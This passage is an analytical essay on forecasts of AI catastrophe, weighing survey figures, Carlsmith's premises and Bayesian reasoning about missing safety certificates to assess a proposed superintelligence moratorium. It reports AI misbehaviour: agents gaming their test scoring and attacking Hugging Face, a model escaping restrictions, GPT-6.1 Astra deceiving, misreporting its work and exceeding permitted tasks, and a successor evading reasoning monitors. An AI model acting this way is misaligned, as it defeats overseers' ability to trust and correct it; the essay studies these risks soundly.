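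They think a literal proof is probably impossible even in principle, because real machines may not behave as the mathematics assumes. In a rowhammer attack, for example, an attacker alters a protected memory cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side of it, even if the circuit diagram supports a proof that this can't happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares also approve of society taking justified risks. If AI were a car, they write, they would be warning that it is heading for a cliff, not asking the driver to pull over because of faulty seatbelts and airbags. Supporting that warning requires looking at the road, because inspecting the car would only reveal faults in the car itself.

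In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a MIRI series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer both criticise a lack of assurance and forecast disaster. They mostly criticise AI companies for not estimating how much risk would remain after all their safeguards. They separately say that, at the field's current level of understanding, disaster is the most likely outcome of creating a superintelligence, and that nobody should need a detailed risk assessment to see this. But they ask the companies to put numbers on their beliefs so that others can criticise them, and a forecast of disaster needs numbers for the same reason.

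### Premises about the world

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast depends on three premises. The first is that training a superintelligence with present methods would give it drives only loosely related to what its developers intended. The second is that if a system far more capable than people acted on such drives, it would kill them or permanently take away their power. The third is that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. All three are claims about the world, covering the system's drives, its actions and people's ability to stop it.

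Human ignorance is meant to support the premise about drives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that in current machine learning, developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding those systems' objectives. But ignorance makes failure likely only if most possible results are bad. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe will almost certainly fail to open it, because only one combination works, but someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can safely buy any kind sold in a supermarket. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a friendly superintelligence is like opening the safe. Someone who expects training on human writing and feedback to produce roughly decent objectives could agree with them about how little developers know and still reject their premise.

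The usual argument for the premise about harm is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective. A system designed to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. So a capable planner has a reason to gain and keep power, whatever its ultimate objective. Carlsmith disputes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise its objective was wrong, arguing that a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

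Correcting the mistake depends on people as well as machines, because somebody has to notice the problem and act in time. A person could accept that training produces the wrong drives and that such drives lead to harm, but expect a series of smaller failures from which developers learn. Most of the disagreement between high and low forecasts is about whether people would correct the mistake in time.

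### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the forecast into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Carlsmith reports their figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

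| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would involve | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
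| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave only 40 per cent to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it and ordinary testing should expose many problems. If the premise is true, though, he expected that less responsible developers would probably deploy dangerous systems anyway, and that others would follow to avoid being left behind. He gave 40 per cent to full disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, would still fall far short of it.

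Small changes to these figures compound. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product from 5 to 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8 per cent. Using low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith got totals of about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

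Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent allows for a large chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, but the forecast claim is about what would happen if somebody did. Leaving out the first two premises roughly doubles the estimate, to 10 per cent. To get above one half, a forecaster would need to assign each of the four remaining premises a probability of about 84 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are that confident, but they have to be confident about every premise.

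Yudkowsky objects to calculations like this and calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower overall probability. When judging a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have presumably mishandled several warnings, so a forecaster should expect them to mishandle the next one too.

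Carlsmith acknowledged both biases. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also pointed out that merging premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. His total is a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true, but he thought such cases added only a percentage point or two for the kind of catastrophe he was considering. In an exchange recorded in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he rejected estimating the chance of a near-optimal future instead, because that would bring in the misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

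The superforecasters' answers partly fit Yudkowsky's objection. When they estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1 per cent, five times the product of their separate answers. Some of the gap may arise only because multiplying the median answers to several questions does not generally give the median of the products. Even the direct estimate is far below one half.

### What surveys and panels have found

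The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 answered this version of the question (Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

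In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The panel answered for two futures, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

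The organisers of a debate at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience. They report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) that the audience gave much higher answers than the researchers had. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend.

| Who answered | Outcome | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | None | 5% |
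| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people, by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI out of control, by 2200 | Human-level general AI by 2070 | 6% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI development continues "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

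The medians hide wide disagreement. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, the mean answer from 1,489 respondents was 18 per cent, and 26 per cent of them put the risk at 25 per cent or more. The rest don't necessarily reject the forecast claim, because the question was not about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. A researcher who answers 10 per cent, thinks there is an even chance that anyone ever builds a superintelligence, and expects no catastrophe otherwise must put the risk from building it at 20 per cent. Still, most respondents' answers would imply that a superintelligence would probably be catastrophic only if they thought one was quite unlikely to be built.

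Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. Asking about extinction may well make people think it more likely, and nobody can check the answers against past cases. But framing is a poor explanation for the median answer doubling between 2023 and 2024, since the question was the same. The mix of respondents may have changed, or they may have changed their minds as AI improved.

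Many individual estimates appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures cover different periods and conditions. They also depend on when each person expects superintelligence, since someone who expects it soon will give a higher figure for the next decade than an equally pessimistic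 person who expects it later.

Statements without numbers are even harder to compare, because people could use the same words for a risk of 5 per cent or 50 per cent. For example, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

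People who give such estimates publicly are also an unusual group. Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, was one of twelve current and former AI company employees interviewed for a published series. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit the twelve were not representative and included too many safety staff. Carlsmith similarly said that most of the people with whom he discussed the subject were already worried about it.

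A researcher can support slowing AI development without predicting catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want this because of a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or because of harms unrelated to extinction.

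### Reasons for expecting people to cope

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. So the typical expert expects serious harm from AI, but not the death of a tenth of humanity. Some panellists said smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before one that large could happen.

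Carlsmith argues that AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and do a lot of damage before people contained them. After each incident, companies could recall products and governments could pass laws or make agreements. A bad enough scare might even lead to worldwide bans that would be out of the question today. There are precedents for such restraint. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

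He also describes how correction could fail. AI that automates AI research might improve too fast for institutions to learn from its failures. Developers who skip an expensive safety measure gain an advantage over those who adopt it. And a system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after release, until being caught would have few consequences for it.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. The company contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but about ten weeks later another model escaped its restrictions, despite the changes the company had made since. OpenAI was able to correct both failures because the systems could not resist correction, but a superintelligence might be able to resist it.

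The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives another reason for optimism in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. A misaligned superintelligence might likewise face many other superintelligences working for people. Greater intelligence would help defenders as well as attackers. Barak also expects the effort needed for an attack to grow faster than its scale, which would make killing everyone extremely hard.

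Barak accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, so his argument requires several of comparable ability, most of them on the side of people. That is doubtful if developers build them all with similar methods, because a training fault that gives one system unintended drives could give the defending systems similar ones. Carlsmith adds that misaligned systems might cooperate against humans even when their objectives differ. But differing objectives would also give them reasons to betray one another, and it is hard to say in advance which would happen.

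A superintelligence would also have to get things done in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that an AI trying to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. If that were easy, he argues, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that researchers already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much more capable system could trick someone into making and releasing the virus.

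Xing's point is a good reason to doubt any particular story about a plague, especially one in which the AI succeeds on the first attempt. Larsen's reply shows that a route exists, but not that it would probably work. The forecast doesn't depend on a virus, though. In Carlsmith's account, people could lose control to a system that gained much of its power peacefully by selling useful services.

In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Nobody can directly test a prediction of extinction in advance, but the same is true of a prediction that everything will be fine. Researchers can test some of the premises, such as whether current training methods produce unintended objectives.

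The Hugging Face attack is some evidence on that premise. According to Smartmania, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, mainly to find out how their test was scored and outwit it. Nobody had intended this. The agents cooperated to get a better score and harmed an outside company in the process, but there is no sign that they sought power over people for its own sake. Investigators could also reconstruct what had happened from the 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

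People disagree about how far such evidence applies to a superintelligence. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so that developers can try out safety methods now and discard those that don't work. If he is right, each fault that developers find and fix in a current model should somewhat lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Someone who expects a system to behave differently once it can overpower its developers will learn much less from those repairs. The attack is some evidence that training produces unintended drives, but it gives little indication of whether people could recover if a far more capable system had them.

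### How far forecasts can differ when assurance is missing

Barak wants developers to be able to guarantee that a system complies with its specification, as reliably as its use requires. He says nobody knows how to do this today, so his optimism does not come from thinking anyone can show a superintelligence to be safe. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the state of safety research and still disagree about what would happen if a company built a superintelligence tomorrow.

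More evidence that assurance is missing would do little to settle that disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group mostly chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI systems would show harmful power-seeking. Resolving one group's main uncertainties would often not have persuaded the other. The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer time horizons, so some of their disagreement was about timing.

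People who agree that nobody can show a powerful planning system to be safe can still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, as the table of Carlsmith's premises shows. Suppose they also accept that people will be able to build such systems, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. This is more than the assurance claim requires. Carlsmith's original figures then give a 26 per cent chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, and the superforecasters' figures give about 1 per cent. Someone who put 95 per cent on each of the two remaining steps would get 90 per cent.

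## When missing assurance is evidence of danger

The lack of assurance that a superintelligence is safe supports a forecast of catastrophe only to the extent that a safe system would have obtained that assurance. Similarly, a missing inspection certificate should worry a used-car buyer in a country where almost every roadworthy car has one, but the buyer learns nothing from it in a country where nobody inspects cars.

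### Bayes' rule and the missing certificate

Under Bayes' rule, how much an observation should change a probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the observation is that a system has no safety certificate. The hypotheses are that the system is unsafe, meaning it would cause a catastrophe, and that it is safe.

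Take an invented prior probability of 10 per cent that a system is unsafe, and assume that assessors never certify an unsafe one. If they certify a share *c* of the safe systems, then all the unsafe systems and a share 1 − *c* of the safe ones go without. The likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *c*), and the probability that an uncertified system is unsafe is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *c*)).

Imagine 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe. If assessors certify 1 per cent of the 900 safe ones and none of the unsafe ones, 991 systems have no certificate. The 100 unsafe systems make up 10.1 per cent of these, so learning that a system has no certificate should hardly change anyone's estimate of its risk. If assessors instead certify 90 per cent of the safe ones, only 190 systems have no certificate, and about 53 per cent of those are unsafe.

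The forecast claim requires the probability that a system is unsafe to be above one half. If that probability starts at 10 per cent and assessors never certify unsafe systems, a missing certificate raises it above one half only if they certify more than 89 per cent of safe ones. If it starts at 1 per cent, they would have to certify about 99 per cent. The inference is weaker if assessors sometimes certify unsafe systems. Starting from 10 per cent, a missing certificate raises the probability to 53 per cent if assessors certify 90 per cent of safe systems and no unsafe ones, but only to 36 per cent if they also certify half of the unsafe ones. If they certify safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, a missing certificate is no evidence of danger, however common certificates are.

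For superintelligence today, *c* is close to zero, because a safe system would face the same obstacles to certification as a dangerous one. Its clean test record would be far too short to establish a low rate of catastrophe, and assessors could not tell it apart from a system hiding its objectives. Learning that a system has no certificate should therefore leave someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe about where it was, whether that was 10 per cent or 90.

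The share of safe systems that assessors certify would rise if researchers found a method that worked for most safe designs, and most developers used it and gave assessors the access they needed. If the method worked for 95 per cent of safe systems, and the developers of 95 per cent of those used it, assessors would certify about 90 per cent of safe systems. Progress in safety research would therefore make a missing certificate stronger evidence of danger. Aviation is already much closer to that position. Manufacturers of sound airliners usually obtain certificates, so a regulator's refusal to certify an airliner would be good evidence that it is unsafe.

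### Why the certificate is missing

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, failing to find it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less probable. The saying is easier to defend as a claim that the change is usually small. Yudkowsky similarly argues on the website Read the Sequences that gaps in the fossil record are very weak evidence that intermediate species never existed, because animals rarely leave fossils.

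Sober adds that people should reason from the most detailed description of what they observed. A fossil intermediate between two species favours the view that they share an ancestor. A biologist who finds other fossils instead can truthfully report finding no intermediate, but should reason from the particular fossils found, which may not favour separate ancestry.

The statement "Nobody has shown that this system is safe" is similarly vague. It is true if no method of certification exists, if a method exists but nobody tried it, if a serious attempt failed, or if testers found a fault. Anyone who knows which of these is true should reason from that. The table again uses a 10 per cent starting chance that a system is unsafe, and assessors who never certify an unsafe system. All the figures are invented.

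| What happened | Further assumption | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No method exists | None | 10% |
| Nobody tried the method | Developers' choice has nothing to do with safety | 10% |
| Nobody tried the method | Developers skip it for 60% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones | 25% |
| A serious attempt failed | 95% of safe systems would have passed | 69% |
| A serious attempt failed | 1% of safe systems would have passed | 10% |
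| Testers found a fault | 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones have it | 47% |

A developer's failure to attempt certification is a bad sign only if developers with private doubts are more likely to avoid the test. A failed attempt is alarming if safe systems usually pass. But an attempt to certify a superintelligence with present methods would be close to the table row in which only 1 per cent of safe systems pass, so failure would be weak evidence of danger. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" ratings also came from inconclusive tests. American drug law treats inconclusive results and evidence of danger as separate grounds for refusing approval.

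Testers who find a fault have learned something about the system itself. But in the table, the fault is weaker evidence of danger than failing a reliable certification test, because one in ten safe systems also has the fault.

### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September after its own tests found faults. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Yet it was better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain,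 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

These results are evidence about how the model behaves, and they give more reason to expect some kinds of harm. They are much weaker evidence that it would have caused a catastrophe. A model can exceed its instructions and misreport its work without being able or inclined to overpower people. OpenAI had also set the standard itself, and Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet" it.

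The faults' implications for later systems depend on their cause, which OpenAI said it would investigate. More persistent successors should be worse if persistence training generally makes models less careful about permission, but not necessarily if the cause was specific to one training run.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had mixed results. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

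thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. He may be right, but the scores can't settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra is actually less safe than GPT-6 Astra. On the other side, OpenAI's testers did catch the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a modest reason to think that they would have noticed equally large ones in its successor.

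### Treating a gun as loaded

People can sensibly act as if something is dangerous without believing that it is. American Rifleman's *Always Loaded* quotes a common safety rule: "Treat every gun as though it was loaded, until verified otherwise." The columnist objects that someone who has checked a gun might then feel free to point it at people. American Rifleman's *All Guns are Always Loaded* prefers the unconditional statement in its title. That may be better training, but it is not literally true. Someone who follows the rule faithfully would not bet at even odds that an unfamiliar gun in a shop is loaded. The rule makes sense because caution takes little effort and a mistake can kill, and it would still make sense if only one gun in 1,000 were loaded.

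The philosopher Douglas Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, describes a similar case on a flight from Chicago. The pilot told passengers to fasten their seat belts, adding that there was no evidence of further turbulence but that it was better to err on the side of safety. An unnecessary announcement would be a small nuisance, but omitting a necessary one could lead to injuries. Walton calls the pilot's assumption a presumption, a proposition people accept provisionally, without enough evidence to prove it, so that they can continue a discussion or make a decision. A passenger who took the announcement as a forecast of turbulence would have misunderstood it.

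Walton goes further and suggests that the pilot could be right to make the announcement even if a calculation of downsides and probabilities favoured saying nothing, because the burden of proof favours safety. This is harder to accept, because the announcement seems overcautious if turbulence is so unlikely that the nuisance outweighs the risk.

Bodlović (2019), in *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*, argues that Walton treats presumptions and arguments from ignorance as too similar. Some presumptions rest on good evidence, as when lost tourists trust directions from a local who has no reason to lie. Others are practical. On the account Bodlović takes from earlier philosophers, a practical presumption is appropriate when the evidence does not settle a question, people must make a decision that depends on the answer, and acting as if one answer were true is better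 justified, perhaps because it is safer. The presumption stands until someone gives a good enough reason to drop it. A rule that treats every superintelligence as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise would be a practical presumption, and adopting it would not give legislators any evidence of danger.

A lack of evidence sometimes justifies a belief. Walton contrasts a person who vanished from a city years ago with a hiker lost in freezing mountains where nobody has ever survived a week. The law may presume that the city-dweller is dead, although people can easily live for years without being in touch. With the hiker, the lack of any sign of survival is itself evidence of death. Historians can similarly conclude that the Romans did not award military decorations posthumously, because historians have found no such awards on tombstones or in written records, where they would probably have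 appeared.

Failing to prove one's innocence is not always evidence of guilt. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) includes the Salem witch trials among its examples of misusing arguments from lack of proof. Walton also discusses a television interview in which Glenn Beck asked Keith Ellison, newly elected as the first Muslim member of Congress, to prove that he was not working with the country's enemies. A loyal congressman could hardly prove this any better than a disloyal one, so failing to prove it would be no evidence against him. A safe superintelligence would at present be in much the same position, because it could hardly prove its safety any better than an unsafe one could.

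### From unverifiable to probably fatal

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy begin with missing assurance and end with a forecast in their Nautilus essay *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They conclude that even "safer AI" amounts to playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". In a six-chamber revolver, that suggests five rounds, or about an 83 per cent chance of death.

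They open by comparing people to ants beside a superintelligence, with "benign neglect" the best people could hope for. They then argue that to control such a system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They add that current systems are black boxes and that nobody could predict a superintelligence's particular actions even from its goals, so people can't verify their own conclusions about its plans. These points all concern what people can know, and if they are correct, they support the assurance claim.

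Hunt and Yampolskiy then raise the standard of proof. They write that even mathematical proofs and ordinary software deserve only probabilistic confidence, which is "not acceptable" when the stakes are this high. But no system could meet a standard that mathematical proofs fail, so under this standard *c* is exactly zero, and a superintelligence's failure to meet it is no evidence of danger. They next place the burden of proof on companies, which is a view about who should supply the evidence. Later they write that people have "no way of knowing" what a superintelligence's activities would mean for human survival. Someone with no opinion about whether catastrophe is likely could agree with almost everything they have written up to this point.

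They make firmer predictions in their replies to objections. They write that a superintelligence will "very likely" find ways around any limits its designers build in, just as humans have gone beyond their evolutionary programming. Their example is that people have learned to care about all of humanity and not just their own tribe, which suggests that a system could escape its programming and become kinder. They add that a superintelligence would anticipate and counter every attempt to switch it off, to achieve its goals. The earlier argument that nobody can predict such a system does not support these claims about its abilities and motives.

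The essay next claims that when much stronger entities meet weaker ones, the weaker are "generally crushed or subjugated". This premise could take the argument from loss of control to disaster. There are many historical examples, including colonial conquests and the species that people have driven extinct. But the stronger parties in those examples had evolved and competed for land and food, and the weaker parties had not designed them. The comparison is apt if training gives AI systems nearly arbitrary objectives rather than roughly decent ones, but the essay does not establish which kind training produces.

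Hunt and Yampolskiy next argue that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. This is a reason not to trust good behaviour, so it again supports the claim about assurance. They then discuss OpenAI's plan, announced that summer, to solve the alignment problem within four years. They write that "we know already" that the plan cannot succeed, but two sentences later they say only that they have "suggested" the problem is unsolvable.

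In its next paragraph, the paper calls it "all but certain" that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, will escape human control before long if companies keep developing it. This is the decisive step, because it turns the lack of any guarantee of control into a prediction that control will fail. A driver has no guarantee that the brakes will work, but they usually do. The image of the loaded revolver then goes further, from AI escaping control to people dying.

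Hunt argues that any safeguards will be imperfect and that a superintelligence "will exploit any tiny hole, no matter how small", which might close the first gap in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. This helps, but a system also needs a motive to exploit the hole, and one with decent objectives might have none. To reach the essay's conclusion, Hunt and Yampolskiy need evidence about training and AI behaviour showing that almost any superintelligence would want to escape, would succeed, and would then destroy or subjugate people. The limits of verification don't establish this.

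Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on AI safety at the time, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". This seems right, and it means Hunt has to show that no safeguards will be good enough. Hunt and Yampolskiy accept the same argument for impossibility, but their estimates of the chance of aligned and controllable AI differ by a factor of ten billion. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise that chance from 1 per cent to perhaps 2. Hunt thought it more likely to go from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

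By Bayes' rule, a missing certificate raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10 to 83 per cent only if unsafe systems are 45 times as likely as safe ones to lack a certificate. Assessors would therefore have to certify about 98 per cent of safe systems, but Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that they could never certify any. A stronger argument for impossibility therefore makes a missing certificate weaker evidence for their forecast.

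Yampolskiy has since made an argument that depends less on the system's motives. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one would pass 50 per cent after 69 years and keep rising towards certainty, which is a serious reason to worry about the long run. But if the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 per cent. The argument needs evidence that the yearly risk would not fall quickly and that a single failure would be fatal.

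### When faults go undetected

Hunt and Yampolskiy could reply that the reasons a safety certificate is missing matter, even if its absence alone does not. Researchers' long failure to solve a problem is some evidence that it is hard. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that researchers would by now have had an 80 per cent chance of learning to certify safe systems if it were easy and a 5 per cent chance if it were hard. Their failure then raises the probability that it is hard from 50 to 83 per cent. If a superintelligence would have a 15 per cent chance of being catastrophic in the hard case and a 5 per cent chance in the easy one, the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 10 to about 13 per cent.

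The rise would be larger if the two cases differed more. But the failure is weaker evidence if few people have worked on the problem, or if they have lacked the systems they needed to study. Showing that something is safe can also be much harder than making it safe. Testing could never show that airliner software was safe enough, yet airliners became extremely safe, largely because their makers could learn from crashes.

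Poor detection also makes systems more dangerous, because developers can't remove faults they can't find. Suppose 300 of 1,000 trained models have a serious fault, and the developer discards every model in which it finds one. If its tests catch 90 per cent of the faulty models, 730 models remain, and 4 per cent of them are faulty. If the tests catch only 10 per cent, 970 models remain, and 28 per cent are faulty.

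Forecasters have good reason to care about the state of testing, but poor tests can't leave in more faults than training produced. If only 10 of 1,000 models had a serious fault, useless tests would leave 1 per cent of them faulty. To get from poor testing to a probability of a catastrophic fault above one half, a forecaster must already believe that training usually produces such faults. Most people who estimate AI risk also know that developers can't verify their systems, so their figures probably allow for this already, and raising them for the same reason would count it twice.

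Tests can do harm if developers use them carelessly. A developer who retrains a model until it passes may teach it to hide a fault that is still there, so its test results would improve without the model becoming safer. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitoring is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although that improvement may have other causes.

### No proof of danger

Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but this is weak evidence that it would be safe, although some people infer safety from it. It would be good evidence only if researchers could usually prove that a dangerous system is dangerous, and they can't. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and researchers never wrongly judge a safe system to be unsafe. If they could identify 1 per cent of unsafe systems, the lack of a proof would lower the probability only to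 9.9 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent if they could identify 90 per cent.

*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses Walton's example of quintozene, a fungicide. The conclusion that it does not harm people rests partly on a lack of evidence of harm and partly on what scientists learned from experiments. If those experiments would probably have revealed a danger, finding none is evidence of safety. Nobody can run comparable experiments on a superintelligence before one exists. Even a search that would expose nine in ten dangerous systems could find nothing and still fall far short of assurance, because a remaining 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be more than a thousand times the illustrative threshold of one in 100,000.

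## What missing assurance justifies in policy

Lawmakers do not need to believe that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe to forbid companies from building one. They can prohibit anyone from building one until somebody shows that the risk is below a threshold. Such a rule is a practical presumption, like treating an unfamiliar gun as loaded, so its supporters have to argue that following it would lead to better outcomes than not following it.

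### The rule and when it ends

To apply the rule, a legislature has to specify a harm, the highest acceptable probability of that harm, who must supply the evidence and who judges it. It also has to specify how confident the judges must be, which most proposals leave out. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the overall risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000, and a developer claims to have shown that its system's risk is below one in 100,000. If the demonstration is mistaken, then for all the regulator knows, catastrophe could be certain. By the formula in the first section, the regulator should accept the claim only if it is about 99.99 per cent confident in the demonstration.

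The rule most directly justifies licensing individual systems. Until someone has a method for judging applications, a conditional moratorium makes more sense. It stops a company from spending billions on a system and then pressing the regulator to approve it so the company can recover the money.

Under either policy, the burden of proof falls on developers, who have the systems, the training records and the money for tests. The rule also justifies public funding for assurance research, because it keeps harmless systems off the market along with dangerous ones. A better way of telling them apart would release mainly the harmless ones, whereas loosening the threshold would release some of both.

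A ban on a particular system for lack of assurance ends when its developer meets the safety standard. A moratorium on the whole class ends when researchers can reliably tell whether a system meets that standard, and licensing then replaces it. Missing assurance can't justify a ban that would continue once the assurance exists, so people who want such a ban need another reason, such as a belief that machines should never surpass humans.

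### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had over 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction but gives no probability for any of them, so someone can sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

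The Statement uses scientific consensus instead of a risk threshold, so the signatories don't have to agree on a number and scientists can consider every kind of evidence. But it doesn't specify which scientists have to agree, how many of them, or how small a risk counts as safe. Two researchers could both put the risk at one in 1,000 and disagree about whether that is safe. Scientists might also agree too early on weak evidence, or a determined minority might keep disagreeing despite strong evidence.

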